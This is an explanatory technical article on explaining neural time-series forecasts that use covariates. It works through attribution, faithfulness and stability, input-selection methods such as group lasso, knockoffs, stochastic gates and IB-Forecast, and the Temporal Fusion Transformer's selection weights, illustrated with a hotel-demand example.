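# Explaining neural time-series forecasts that use covariates: selecting inputs, attributing forecasts, and whether the attributions can be trusted

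## Covariates in forecasting and what an attribution claims

Time-series forecasting uses a quantity's past values to predict its future ones, such as next week's hotel bookings, tomorrow's electricity load or a month's sales of one grocery item. Most such quantities also respond to outside factors, so many forecasting models take in prices, promotions, the weather or the strictness of government restrictions as well. Statisticians call these additional inputs covariates, or exogenous variables. When the model is a large neural network, nobody can tell from its parameters how much one covariate contributed to one forecast. An attribution is a number assigned to each input, meant to show its share of the forecast or its degree of influence on it.

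### The task and its inputs

Every forecast has a cutoff, a time T after which the forecaster has no observations of the target series. The forecaster uses the most recent stretch of that series, the history window, to predict its values over the next H time steps, the horizon. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019) sorts the remaining inputs by when their values become available, and most later work does the same.

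Static covariates never change over the series. A shop's location is one, and it matters because, as Arik and Pfister (2021), in *Interpretable Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, point out, a rural store may be busiest at weekends and a downtown store after office hours. Past-only covariates, such as customer footfall or measured mobility, stop at the cutoff like the target itself. Known-future covariates come with values for the whole horizon: the day of the week, public holidays, a planned promotion. Put together:

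forecast for T+1 … T+H = f(target up to T, past-only covariates up to T, known-future covariates up to T+H, static covariates)

Whether a covariate is past-only or known-future depends on the deployment as much as on the variable. Measured temperature is past-only, while a weather forecast can serve as a known-future covariate. Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, gave a grocery forecasting model only past promotion flags, reasoning that a shop may not know its future promotions. An earlier competition entry on the same data used both past and future promotions.

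Designers have to build these roles into the network. *Timestral* (2026) is a time-series foundation model, a forecaster pretrained on many series and applied to new ones without further training. It lets known-future covariates draw information only from one another. Otherwise, a promotion flag could pick up Thursday's sales during training and carry them back to Wednesday, the point from which the network forecasts Thursday.

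Covariates improve accuracy, but unevenly. On 42 tasks in *fev-bench* (2025), the foundation model Chronos-2 had a skill score (the percentage by which it reduces a simple baseline's error) of 47.0% with covariates and 40.9% without. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of 6.3 percentage points on tasks with known-future covariates and 2.7 on tasks with past-only ones. Kechyn's promotion flags reduced the error only from 0.6137 to 0.6102. *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2025), which also tested Chronos-2, found that the effects differed substantially across horizons and covariates.

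### Why one network serves many series

A chain with 400 hotels could fit 400 models. It will usually do better to fit one, which forecasters call a global model. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, explain why. A single series is short and its successive values depend on each other, so a flexible model fitted to it alone learns the noise. Their formal argument starts from a standard bound in learning theory, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

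error on new data < error on training data + √[(log M + log(2/δ)) / 2N]

Here N is the number of observations and M is the number of functions the method could have picked. If the chain fits K hotels separately, it picks one of M^K combinations, and log M grows to K log M. With one shared function, the term stays at log M regardless of the number of hotels, so the chain can use a much more complex function. Sharing doesn't rule out any forecast in principle, because two hotels with different pasts give the function different inputs, and with a long enough memory it may return a different output for each.

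The bound assumes independent observations and describes the worst case, so the track record of global models is stronger evidence. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) lists retail, electricity, water and gas demand among the fields where global models have been the most accurate. Kechyn's single network covers 174,685 combinations of store and item, and uses eight learned numbers per series to treat them differently.

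Sharing one network across many series also changes which covariates can receive a share of the forecast. A hotel's location never changes, so comparing the hotel with its own past can't give location a share. If the network is fitted to 400 hotels, location can receive a share because it differs between them.

### A forecast small enough to check by hand

Suppose one hotel forecasts next week's demand, in rooms per night, like this:

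demand = 50 + 0.5 × last week's demand − 10 × closure index − 0.2 × percentage cut in mobility

The closure index runs from 0 (everything open) to 1 (full closure). The government has announced next week's value, so the index is a known-future covariate. The cut in mobility is a past-only covariate that measures how far travel fell below normal last week. Last week's demand is part of the series' own history and so, strictly speaking, not a covariate, but it gets a share like the other inputs.

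With today's inputs the forecast is 50 + 40 − 10 − 8 = 72. With the average inputs from the training data it is 50 + 45 − 5 − 4 = 86. An attribution divides the difference of −14 among the inputs.

| Input | Today | Training average | Weight | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last week's demand | 80 | 90 | 0.5 | −5 |
| Closure index | 1 | 0.5 | −10 | −5 |
| Cut in mobility (%) | 40 | 20 | −0.2 | −4 |

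An input's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all orders in which the inputs could be revealed. For a linear model, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives this value as weight × (today's value − average value). The formula holds when we replace a hidden input without regard to the values of the others.

The averages are one possible choice of reference values, which stand in for inputs treated as absent. If we instead compare today with an open week, with no closures, no cut in mobility and last week's demand at 90, the comparison forecast is 95. The gap becomes −23 and the closure share doubles to −10, though the formula and today's inputs are the same. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every additive attribution has such a reference, stated or not, and that the attribution means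 little to a reader who doesn't know the reference.

Attributing a forecast is different from selecting its inputs. Dropping mobility from the hotel's formula is selection, while the −4 is attribution. An analyst can select inputs once for the whole dataset or separately for each forecast, a distinction that *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) draws between global and local methods. A list of selected inputs doesn't give each input's share of the forecast, and it can also mislead. The same paper describes a selector for handwritten digits that learned to encode its predicted digit in the pattern of inputs it kept, so the pattern did not show which inputs mattered.

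Attribution is more useful for real networks than for this formula. Kechyn's network takes 90 days of sales and 90 days of promotion flags and forecasts 16 days, so a complete attribution for one series has 2,880 numbers, one for each pair of input and forecast day.

### Three different claims

An analyst who reports that closures account for −5 of today's forecast could mean one of three things.

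On the modest reading, an attribution describes the model. The formula contains a closure term, and raising the index from 0.5 to 1 lowers the output by 5. Anyone who can run the model can check this by changing the input, and the result holds even if the model forecasts badly.

Another reading is that closure data help to predict demand. This can be tested by refitting the forecaster without the covariate and measuring how much accuracy it loses. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, call this leave-one-covariate-out importance, and they distinguish an input's importance to one fitted model from its importance to a learning method or to the process that generated the data. The hotel example shows that these can differ. Suppose the cut in mobility was exactly 40 times the closure index throughout the training data, as it is in both cases above. Then the formula 50 + 0.5 × last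 week's demand − 0.45 × mobility cut still gives 72 today and 86 on average. Dropping closures therefore loses no accuracy, although the original formula uses them.

Whether an input helps depends on which other inputs the forecaster has. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, distinguish an input's association with the target on its own from its association given the other inputs, and neither implies the other. A noisy copy of a useful input predicts well alone but adds nothing once the forecaster has the original. If the target is whether two fair coin flips match, neither flip alone helps predict it, but both together determine it.

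Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality without body mass index. One version of the Shapley value, which fills in missing inputs with values that are likely given the known ones, still gave the index credit because it correlates in the data with waist size and other inputs the model did use. That credit is wrong as an account of the model, but it is useful to someone looking for a variable the model depends on by proxy.

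The strongest reading of the attribution is that closures cut demand, so lifting them would bring guests back. Setting the index to 0 raises the formula's output by 10, but actual bookings might not change. Governments tend to close things when infections rise, and travellers would then stay home even without closures. Infections are therefore a confounder, a variable that influences both the covariate and the outcome. Splitting the −14 more carefully would not reveal this.

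### Faithful, stable, plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, two properties of explanations that readers confuse. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. In the hotel example, crediting any share to rainfall is unfaithful because the formula has no rainfall term. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. Attributing the whole −14 to closures would convince most hotel managers, but it would be unfaithful to the formula. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people should not judge faithfulness, because those who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also recommend grading faithfulness by degree, because an explanation simpler than the model will differ from it somewhere.

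An explanation is stable if it changes little when something minor changes. One definition collected in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) is that similar cases have similar explanations. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, also include stability under retraining, redundant inputs and mild shifts in the data. If next month's refit moved the closure share from −5 to −4.8, the explanation would be stable.

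A refit could also produce the formula 50 + 0.5 × last week's demand − 18 × closure index. The forecast is still 72, but the attribution now assigns −9 to closures and 0 to mobility. Both attributions are faithful to their own formulas, but a manager who received them a month apart would reasonably distrust both. Sengupta and colleagues therefore offer their stability index as a complement to tests of faithfulness. The two formulas give different forecasts only when closures and mobility stop moving together. With full closure and no cut in mobility, for example, the original gives 80 and the refit gives 72.

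### Four ways to explain a forecaster

Researchers disagree about how to get trustworthy shares out of a network, and they fall roughly into four camps.

One approach restricts the inputs. In *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) build a forecaster that selects a small part of the history window and forecasts from that part and each series' level, scale and seasonal pattern. The observations it leaves out can affect the forecast only through those three quantities. Their models needed 14–20% of the observations to forecast with low error. They criticize designers of other interpretable forecasters for rarely checking whether the structures their models display are faithful.

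Lim and colleagues, at Oxford and Google, prefer reading a model's own weights to applying general-purpose explainers after training, which they object to because these ignore the order of time steps. Their Temporal Fusion Transformer computes a selection weight for each covariate and uses it in its own calculation, so the weight can be inspected without further computation. On retail data, Arik and Pfister report that the largest weights among the known-future covariates went to promotion periods and national holidays.

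Tomioka and Yoshimura (2026) designed *PatchDecomp*, a network whose forecast is a sum with one term for each stretch of each input series, including covariates. The list of terms is the explanation, and it gives each input's share of the output, which a weight on an input does not. Tomioka and Yoshimura argue against reading attention weights (the weights by which such networks mix information across inputs) as explanations because these weights cover one step of the calculation, whereas the sum covers it from input to output.

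All three approaches require the user to adopt a particular kind of network. Kechyn addresses the needs of people who already have a network in service and don't want to retrain, revalidate and redeploy it to learn why yesterday's forecast was high. They can instead explain a forecast afterwards by withholding parts of the input, running the unchanged model again and recording how the forecast changes. Shapley methods also work this way.

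Jacovi and Goldberg's warning applies to the three built-in designs as much as to the fourth, because the claim that a design is "inherently interpretable" has to be tested.

A more basic objection is that none of the four measures causal effects. Each describes a fitted model, and the model learned from records of what happened, not from experiments. Kechyn states that a large share for promotions means the model relies on them, not that they cause sales. Arik and Pfister are less careful, writing that one can observe "how different variables impact retail sales" from the weights. That is a causal claim, but the weights are only evidence of what the model relies on.

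Mistaking an association for a causal effect matters most with known-future covariates, because a planner can enter two different closure schedules and compare the forecasts. Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, tested four foundation models on such what-if questions, using simulated data with known effects. When the confounder was hidden, all four models mixed the association with the causal effect in their answers, three of them more than an ordinary regression would.

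## Explaining by selection: forecasters that see only some inputs

The case for explaining forecasts by selection rests on the fact that a forecaster cannot use a covariate it never receives. For example, the hotel formula refitted without mobility is 50 + 0.5 × last week's demand − 18 × closure index. Its forecast does not depend on the mobility figure for any hotel or week, and we can establish this without reference values or thousands of trial runs.

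The exclusion has to be total, though. Hu and Ai (2026), in *Exogenous Dropout*, built a forecaster with a learned gate between 0 and 1 that scales the influence of all covariates together. At 0, the forecast would depend only on the target's own history. On electricity prices the gate averaged 0.73 in normal use. When they replaced every covariate with zeros, it fell only to 0.60, although the covariates no longer carried any information. An analyst can therefore learn little from a partly open gate about whether a covariate is useful. Most of the methods below aim for exact zeros instead.

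### Choosing before training, or by retraining

A filter scores each covariate before training and drops those with low scores. For example, *A Novel Deep Learning Model for Hotel Demand and Revenue Prediction* (Farhangi, Huang and Guo, 2022) drops static features whose Spearman rank correlation lies between −0.3 and 0.3. This correlation compares the order of values and ignores their size, so it detects any relationship that steadily rises or falls.

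Filters take little compute and work with any forecaster. But they score covariates one at a time, so a filter would discard both coin flips in the earlier example. It would also keep both a useful covariate and its near-copy.

A wrapper scores covariates by how a fitted model uses them. Recursive feature elimination, for example, fits the model on all covariates, drops the least important one, refits, and repeats. Komodromos, Malialis and Kolios (2025), in *Investigating Forecasting Models for Pandemic Infections Using Heterogeneous Data Sources*, did this for COVID-19 infections in Cyprus with XGBoost, a method that sums many small decision trees. They combined it with XGBoost's own importance ranking and some trial and error, then made the final selection by hand. Intensive-care cases and intubations had a correlation of 0.97, so they removed the duplication. The individual policy indices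 scored low because they barely changed for months at a time, and only the overall stringency index was kept. These low scores reflect the lack of variation in the data, since a model can learn almost nothing from a rule that stays in force for a year, whatever the rule's effect on infections.

Wrappers need a separate training run for each subset of covariates they test, so trying every subset of 20 covariates would take 1,048,576 runs. Eliminating covariates one step at a time takes at most 20 runs but can miss the best subset. *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) gives the amount of computation wrappers need, which is greatest for neural networks, as a reason to select covariates during training instead.

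### Penalties that produce exact zeros

The oldest way to select inputs during training is the lasso, which adds to a linear model's squared error a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, removing their inputs. Selection is more complicated in a neural network because each input has many weights, and all of them must be zero to remove it.

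Tank, Shojaie and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series*, solve this with a group lasso. One series "Granger-causes" another if its past helps to predict the other, which is a claim about prediction and not about intervention. For each target series i they train a separate network gᵢ to minimize

Σₜ (actual value of series i at t − gᵢ(last K values of all series))² + λ Σⱼ ‖Wⱼ‖

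Here Wⱼ contains every first-layer weight applied to series j, at any of the K lags, and ‖Wⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The constant λ sets how heavily the network is penalized for using a series.

Ordinary gradient descent on such a penalty leaves weights that are small but not zero, so the analyst has to pick a cut-off. Tank and colleagues add a step after each gradient update that shortens every Wⱼ by a fixed amount, or sets it to zero if it is shorter than that amount. For example, if the amount is 0.1, the weights (0.3, 0.4), which have length 0.5, shrink to (0.24, 0.32). A Wⱼ of (0.03, 0.04) has length 0.05, so it is set to zero. Once Wⱼ is zero, series j cannot influence the forecast.

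Tank and colleagues point out that zero weights on a series guarantee that the forecast does not depend on it. The forecast can also be independent of a series with non-zero weights, because weights deeper in the network could cancel out, so a series that the model admits is probably used, but not certainly.

A variant of the penalty also selects lags. It replaces ‖Wⱼ‖ with a sum of K terms, the k-th covering the weights for lags k to K. The weights for the longest lag appear in every term, so they are penalized the most. On simulated data with known links, the variant's recovery score (the chance that a real link ranks above an absent one) was 94.5% with 5 lags and 94.3% with 20. The plain group penalty's score fell from 89.2% to 84.2%.

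Choosing λ is harder. In one simulation, λ = 0.01 let in false links, while λ = 0.037 recovered the links perfectly and the lags almost perfectly. The researchers knew the true links because they had generated the data, but a hotel analyst can tune λ only for forecast accuracy, which may favour a different set of links. The design also needs a separate network for each target series, because shared hidden layers would make it hard to include a series for one target and exclude it for another. A chain with 400 hotels would therefore lose the benefits of a global model, including the use of location as a covariate.

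### Knockoffs: limiting false entries

Any of these lists may contain covariates that were selected by chance. Knockoff methods limit the average share of such covariates in a list. *DeepLINK-T* (Zuo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) adapts these methods to time series and neural networks.

For each covariate they generate a fake twin, its knockoff. Swapping any covariates with their twins must leave the joint distribution of the whole set unchanged, and the twins must carry no information about the target beyond what the real covariates carry. Zuo and colleagues train one network on real and fake covariates together and compute an importance from its weights, Zⱼ for covariate j and Z̃ⱼ for its twin. The score is

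Wⱼ = Zⱼ² − Z̃ⱼ²

For a useless covariate the score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many useless covariates have strongly positive ones. The method selects every covariate with Wⱼ ≥ t, where t is the smallest positive threshold for which

(1 + number of scores ≤ −t) / (number of scores ≥ t) ≤ q

and q is the tolerated share of false entries. Zuo and colleagues use q = 0.2. At that setting at least five covariates have to pass, because (1 + 0)/5 is the first fraction that reaches 0.2. A hotel with three covariates would always get an empty list.

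Good twins are hard to make. Zuo and colleagues assume that a few hidden factors drive all the covariates and that each covariate adds its own independent noise. They estimate the factor part with a recurrent network that compresses and reconstructs the covariates, then add fresh noise to make the twins. The limit on false entries depends on this assumption, which may suit bacterial counts but is a poor fit for a closure index that stays at 0 for months and then jumps to 1.

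In simulations with 500 covariates, of which 10 mattered, the share of selected covariates that were false stayed below 0.2 once training was long enough. When the hidden factors also influenced the target directly, networks trained for fewer than 500 passes selected too many false covariates and missed more of the true ones. The limit applies to an average over many datasets, so a single list can still be partly due to chance. Zuo and colleagues ran the method 200 times on the same gut-bacteria data from 36 infants. It selected one genus in all 200 runs and the twentieth-ranked genus in 98.

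DeepLINK-T also uses a network that takes in all the covariates and their twins. To get the guarantee described at the start of the section, the analyst has to train a new forecaster on only the selected covariates.

### Learned gates

A gate multiplies a covariate by 1 or 0 inside the network, so training can select covariates and fit the forecast at the same time. But neural networks learn by following slopes, and an on/off gate has no useful slope.

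*Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* gets around this with noise. The gate for covariate d is z_d = max(0, min(1, μ_d + ε_d)), where μ_d is learned and ε_d is fresh Gaussian noise at each step. Training minimizes

average forecast loss with inputs x_d × z_d + λ Σ_d P(z_d > 0)

The last term is the expected number of open gates, and it is differentiable with respect to μ_d. After training, the noise is removed and the gate becomes max(0, min(1, μ_d)). On the paper's synthetic data, every gate settled at 0 or 1, but when the signal is weak, the analyst may need to stop training early and apply a cut-off such as 0.5. An earlier gate design uses logistic noise. According to the paper, the heavy tails of this noise make training erratic, and the selected covariates vary substantially from run to run.

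These gates select the same inputs for every hotel and every week, which is too rigid if snow depth matters for a ski resort but not for a city hotel. *Contextual Feature Selection with Conditional Stochastic Gates* (2023) makes each gate's probability of opening depend on chosen context variables, which could include location. A model can go further and compute the gates from the entire input, so that it selects inputs separately for each forecast.

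### IB-Forecast in detail

Zheng and colleagues take that last step in IB-Forecast, a forecaster that selects parts of the history window. It is named after the information bottleneck, the principle of keeping only as much of the input as the prediction needs.

It begins by removing what is predictable without looking closely at the window. For each channel (each series in the input) it subtracts the window's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ. It then subtracts a seasonal profile Q, a learned table with one typical value for each phase of the cycle, such as 24 values for hourly data with a daily rhythm. What remains is the deviation:

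D = (X − μ)/σ − Q

The model then cuts D into tokens, each covering 12 consecutive time steps of one channel. A window of 96 steps and 7 channels gives 8 × 7 = 56 tokens. A small transformer (a network that lets tokens exchange information) takes in all the tokens and computes an opening probability p for each token's gate. During training, the model adds logistic noise and opens the gate if the result exceeds ½. After training, it adds no noise and opens the gate if p exceeds ½.

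Zheng and colleagues train these hard gates with a straight-through estimator. The forecast uses the gate's exact value, 0 (shut) or 1 (open), but the weight updates use the slope of a smooth curve in place of the gate, so that slope is only approximately right.

A readout network then forecasts the future deviations D̂ from the open tokens alone, and the model puts back what it removed:

forecast = σ × (D̂ + future part of Q) + μ

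A closed gate sets a deviation to zero, which replaces the actual value with μ + σQ, where μ and σ are the window's mean and standard deviation and Q is the usual deviation for that time of week, in standard deviations. Suppose a hotel averaged 80 rooms over the window with a standard deviation of 10, and Saturdays usually run 1.5 standard deviations above average. Closing the gate on a Saturday replaces the actual figure with 95 rooms. The closed gate therefore treats the stretch it covers as normal for the time of week, whereas zeroing the raw series would represent an empty hotel.

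The loss has four terms:

loss = squared forecast error + β Σ KL(p ‖ π) + λ_b (p̄ − ρ)² + λ_tv × TV

The β term grows as each gate's opening probability p moves away from a preset value π. In the budget term, p̄ is the average opening probability and ρ is the share of the window that the user allows, 0.2 in the studies of explanations. TV counts how often neighbouring tokens switch between open and shut, which favours unbroken stretches. When Zheng and colleagues removed the budget term, every gate opened and the accuracy hardly changed.

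### How much accuracy does it cost?

Forecasters that see only some inputs lost very little accuracy on the benchmarks below. Zheng and colleagues averaged the squared error on standardized data over four horizons, from 96 to 720 steps. The columns include two other forecasters, TQNet (the most accurate black-box model overall) and the Temporal Fusion Transformer.

| Data | IB-Forecast | TQNet | Temporal Fusion Transformer |
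|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformer 1, hourly | 0.438 | 0.441 | 0.581 |
| Electricity transformer 2, hourly | 0.381 | 0.378 | 0.448 |
| Electricity transformer 1, every 15 minutes | 0.383 | 0.377 | 0.487 |
| Electricity transformer 2, every 15 minutes | 0.272 | 0.277 | 0.311 |
| Weather station | 0.244 | 0.242 | 0.275 |
| Overall | 0.344 | 0.343 | 0.420 |

The model's masks let through 13.9%, 16.8% and 20.4% of the input window on the three datasets where this was measured. The masks also beat other explanations in tests that delete inputs.

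The gap to the Temporal Fusion Transformer is less informative than it seems. These benchmarks have no static or known-future covariates, so Zheng and colleagues measured that network's error of 0.420 without the parts that handle them, which make up much of its covariate machinery.

The accuracy and sparsity results may also come from slightly different settings. For transformer 1, hourly, at the shortest horizon, the error is 0.382 in the accuracy comparison but 0.388 for the model that used 13.6% of the window. This matters little, since tight budgets raised squared error by at most 3.5% compared with using the full window. IB-Forecast's largest shortfall was on a traffic dataset with 862 channels, where its error was 9% above TQNet's.

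### Routes around a closed gate

Zheng and colleagues guarantee that, for a given level, scale and seasonal profile, the forecast depends only on the open tokens and the mask (the pattern of open and closed gates). Closed tokens can still influence the forecast through the level, scale and seasonal profile, or through the mask.

One way a closed token can still affect the forecast is through the level μ and scale σ, which are computed from the whole window. If all 12 values in a closed token rise by 8 rooms, the mean of the 96 values rises by one room, and the forecast shifts up with it even if the gate stays shut. Zheng and colleagues disclose this and count μ and σ as part of the explanation, but a user who looks only at the highlighted stretches would miss it.

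The other route is the gate network, which receives every token before closing most of them, so its choice of gates can itself carry information. There are about 150 billion ways to open 11 gates out of 56. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes a digit selector of the kind discussed earlier, trained together with its predictor, as in IB-Forecast. The pair reached 96% accuracy from a single selected pixel, because the pixel's position revealed the digit.

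IB-Forecast probably does nothing so extreme. On synthetic series with planted events that drove the future, its masks ranked the planted positions above others about 91% of the time, which masks that were only a code would not do. A subtler failure is harder to rule out. Jethani and colleagues prove that this kind of joint training favours leaving out inputs that only determine which other inputs matter. In their example, when troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, is abnormal, a heart scan best predicts whether the patient will die, and otherwise a chest X-ray may do better. A selector can use troponin to choose the image and then list only the image.

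In a hotel version of this, the closure index would determine whether the forecast uses last week's demand or older data, but the mask would show only demand. Adding the index to IB-Forecast as another channel would produce this situation by design. Its readout forecasts each channel from that channel's own open tokens, so an open gate on the closure index helps forecast the index itself. The index can affect the demand forecast only by changing which stretches of past demand are open. On datasets with many channels, the gate network handles each channel separately, so the index could not affect the demand forecast at all. Every channel in the benchmarks is both an input and a target, so the results above provide no evidence about selecting policy or static covariates.

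Jethani and colleagues propose checking for hidden codes by training a separate predictor on randomly masked inputs and measuring how well it predicts from the selected ones. This predictor never trained with the selector, so it cannot have learned the code. A fixed list of inputs avoids the problem, because gates that are the same for every forecast cannot carry information about any particular one.

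### Why correlated covariates make the list arbitrary

Even a perfectly enforced list can mislead when covariates move together. In the hotel's training data, closures and mobility always moved together, so the formula with −18 × closure index fits as well as the one with −0.45 × mobility cut. Each uses one covariate, so a penalty on the number of open gates is the same for both. The random starting weights and the noise determine which formula training arrives at.

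A penalty on the size of the weights breaks the tie, but only because mobility is given in percentages, which makes its weight 40 times smaller. If the analyst first puts both covariates on the same scale, as is usual, the tie returns.

*Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* justifies its method with a proof that assumes every covariate on the right list adds information even when all the others are known. When one covariate is an exact copy of another, that assumption fails and there is no single right list. Knockoffs instead tend to drop both closures and mobility. The twin of the closure index has to relate to mobility exactly as the index does, which makes the twin identical to the index. The same holds for mobility, so neither can score higher than its twin.

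Real covariates are rarely exact copies, but near-copies cause much the same trouble. In one synthetic test, Zheng and colleagues planted an event that drove the future and added a weaker, noisier copy of it elsewhere in the same channel. The mask selected the original at β = 0.1 but the copy at β = 0.02. They used β = 0.02 on all but one of their real datasets, and in real data nobody knows which stretches are the originals.

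A forecaster with only the closure index still does not use mobility, and the manager can verify that. But it does not follow that mobility is irrelevant to demand, or that the next refit will leave it out again. An analyst who finds two such covariates can give them a single gate and report them as a pair, so that the list of selected inputs no longer depends on which of the two happened to be selected.

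## Explaining by weights: the Temporal Fusion Transformer

Other networks keep every covariate and compute a selection weight for each one while producing the forecast. Their designers present these weights as explaining the forecast.

There are good reasons to read importance off a network in this way. Training adjusts the weights along with all the other parameters to reduce the forecast error, so the analyst doesn't have to fit a second model to explain the first. The network also computes new weights for every series and time step, so a hotel chain could see holidays weigh more at a beach resort than at an airport hotel, or more in August than in March. The weights need no extra computation, and the Python library PyTorch Forecasting returns them with every forecast.

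### Input attention, the precursor

Qin, Song and colleagues (2017), in *A Dual-Stage Attention-Based Recurrent Neural Network for Time Series Prediction*, applied this idea to a recurrent network, which processes a series one step at a time and carries a memory forward. At each step the network computes a score eₖ for covariate k from that covariate's recent values and from the memory. A softmax then turns the scores into weights:

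αₖ = exp(eₖ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

The weights are positive and sum to 1. The network multiplies each covariate's current value by its weight and passes on only the products.

To test the weights, Qin and colleagues predicted the NASDAQ 100 stock index from 81 share prices and added 81 shuffled copies as noise. The real series got larger weights than the shuffled ones, but the typical error rose from 0.33 to 0.42, which they call comparable. The small weights therefore did not fully remove the effect of the useless inputs on the forecast.

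### Inside the Temporal Fusion Transformer

Lim and colleagues extended the approach to static and known-future covariates and to forecasting many steps at once. They released their network in 2019 and published it in a journal in 2021. Researchers have since applied it to river flow, intensive-care records and COVID-19 cases, among other data.

The network first turns every input at every time step into a vector of the same length, called its embedding. The inputs are the covariates and the past values of the target series. Numeric inputs go through a linear map, and each value of a categorical input, such as a store's city, gets its own learned vector.

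Most of the later steps use the same building block, the gated residual network (GRN). It takes a vector a and, optionally, a second vector c that supplies context:

η₂ = ELU(W₂a + W₃c + b₂)
η₁ = W₁η₂ + b₁
GRN(a, c) = LayerNorm(a + GLU(η₁))

The W's and b's are learned. ELU leaves positive numbers unchanged and flattens large negative ones to a constant. GLU multiplies each number by a learned gate between 0 and 1. If the gates are near 0, the block adds almost nothing to the input a, so the network can skip unneeded processing on a small, noisy dataset. LayerNorm rescales the vector to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then applies a learned gain and shift to each number.

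The variable selection network comes next. At time t it joins the embeddings of all inputs into one long vector Ξₜ and computes a selection weight for each input. It also puts each embedding ξⱼ through a GRN of its own, then adds up the results:

v = Softmax(GRN(Ξₜ, c_s))
ξ̃ⱼ = GRNⱼ(ξⱼ)
combined vector = Σⱼ vⱼ ξ̃ⱼ

For the hotel, this would merge each day's demand, closures and mobility from last week into one vector, and the later layers receive only that vector. The model has three selection networks, one each for static, past and known-future inputs.

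The selected static covariates go through four more GRNs, each of which produces a context vector. One is c_s in the formula above, so a hotel's location can change how much weight closures get. Two others set the starting memory of the recurrent layer, which processes the past days and then the future ones. The fourth, c_e, goes into a GRN that adds static information to the recurrent layer's output at every time step.

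An attention layer then lets each future day draw on earlier days. A standard attention layer has several heads, and each head computes its own weights over the days and its own transformation of each day's content, known as its values. Lim and colleagues point out that because the values differ, the weights alone would not indicate importance. They therefore make all heads share one set of values:

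output = [average over heads of the attention weights] × shared values

If one head gives last Saturday a weight of 0.6 and another gives it 0.2, a layer with shared values multiplies Saturday's content by their average, 0.4. There is no such single factor when each head has its own values.

Lim and colleagues also use only one attention layer, to preserve explainability. With several layers, analysts have to combine the weights, for example by multiplying the layers' weight matrices, which Sarpong and Commey list as a standard method for transformers.

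After a few more gates, a linear layer gives the 10th, 50th and 90th percentile of the target for each future step.

### From weights to an importance table

Lim and colleagues turn weights for single time steps into importances for a dataset by running the trained network over the whole test set, collecting every selection weight each input received, and reporting the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Their main example is the daily sales of a grocery chain, with about 130,000 combinations of product and store. The network takes in 90 days of data and forecasts the next 30. The table shows some of its 28 inputs.

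| Group | Input | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Item number | 0.198 | 0.230 | 0.251 |
| Static | Store number | 0.152 | 0.161 | 0.170 |
| Past | Sales | 0.304 | 0.324 | 0.353 |
| Past | National holiday | 0.131 | 0.138 | 0.145 |
| Past | Promotion | 0.072 | 0.075 | 0.078 |
| Past | Day of week | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| Known future | National holiday | 0.145 | 0.220 | 0.242 |
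| Known future | Promotion | 0.155 | 0.170 | 0.182 |
| Known future | Local holiday | 0.116 | 0.151 | 0.239 |
| Known future | Day of week | 0.029 | 0.065 | 0.089 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that the network selects key inputs that intuitively matter. This is evidence only of what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, and the weights can still mislead. The day of the week has some of the lowest weights, although the attention weights over past days show a weekly pattern in the same data. The network probably gets this pattern from past sales, so a manager who took the low weights to mean that the day of the week doesn't matter would be wrong.

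Percentiles show how much a weight varies between forecasts, which an average hides. On a dataset of stock-market volatility, the known-future weight on the day of the month had a median of 0.635, a 10th percentile of 0.069 and a 90th percentile of 0.913, so the network relied on that input heavily in some forecasts and hardly at all in others. Forecasting software often shows only averages. Darts, another Python library, averages each input's weights over the time steps of a series and plots them as percentages.

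Lim and colleagues also removed one component at a time and retrained the network on four datasets. They measured the P90 loss, an error measure for the 90th-percentile forecast that penalizes a forecast that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high.

| Change to the network | Average rise in P90 loss |
|---|---|
| Recurrent layer or attention layer replaced | more than 6% |
| Computed selection weights replaced by fixed, trainable ones | more than 4.1% |
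| Static covariates added to the other inputs instead of supplying context vectors | more than 2.6% |
| Gates replaced by plain layers | 1.9% |

The second row is good evidence that letting the weights vary between series and days helps. It doesn't test whether covariates with higher weights matter more, which is what a reader of the importance table wants to know.

### Electric load in 2026

In *Interpretable Short-Term Electric Load Forecasting*, Nicola, Ghione and colleagues (2026) forecast the hourly electricity use of a university building in Palermo for the next 24 hours from the previous 168 hours of data. The past inputs were the load and several weather measurements, and the only known-future inputs were the month and the day of the week. The Temporal Fusion Transformer had an average percentage error of 7.40%, compared with 9.87% for a plain recurrent network.

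It also had eight times as many parameters as the recurrent network and took 26 milliseconds per forecast instead of 1.3. Getting the weights therefore takes extra computation unless the forecaster would have chosen this network anyway.

Past load had the highest average weight, and solar irradiance had the highest among the weather variables. Nicola and colleagues then removed the past inputs one by one, starting with the lowest weight but always keeping the calendar variables, and retrained the network each time. The error jumped only when they removed past load, rather than growing in proportion to the weight removed. They infer that a network with just past load and the calendar could do about as well as the full one.

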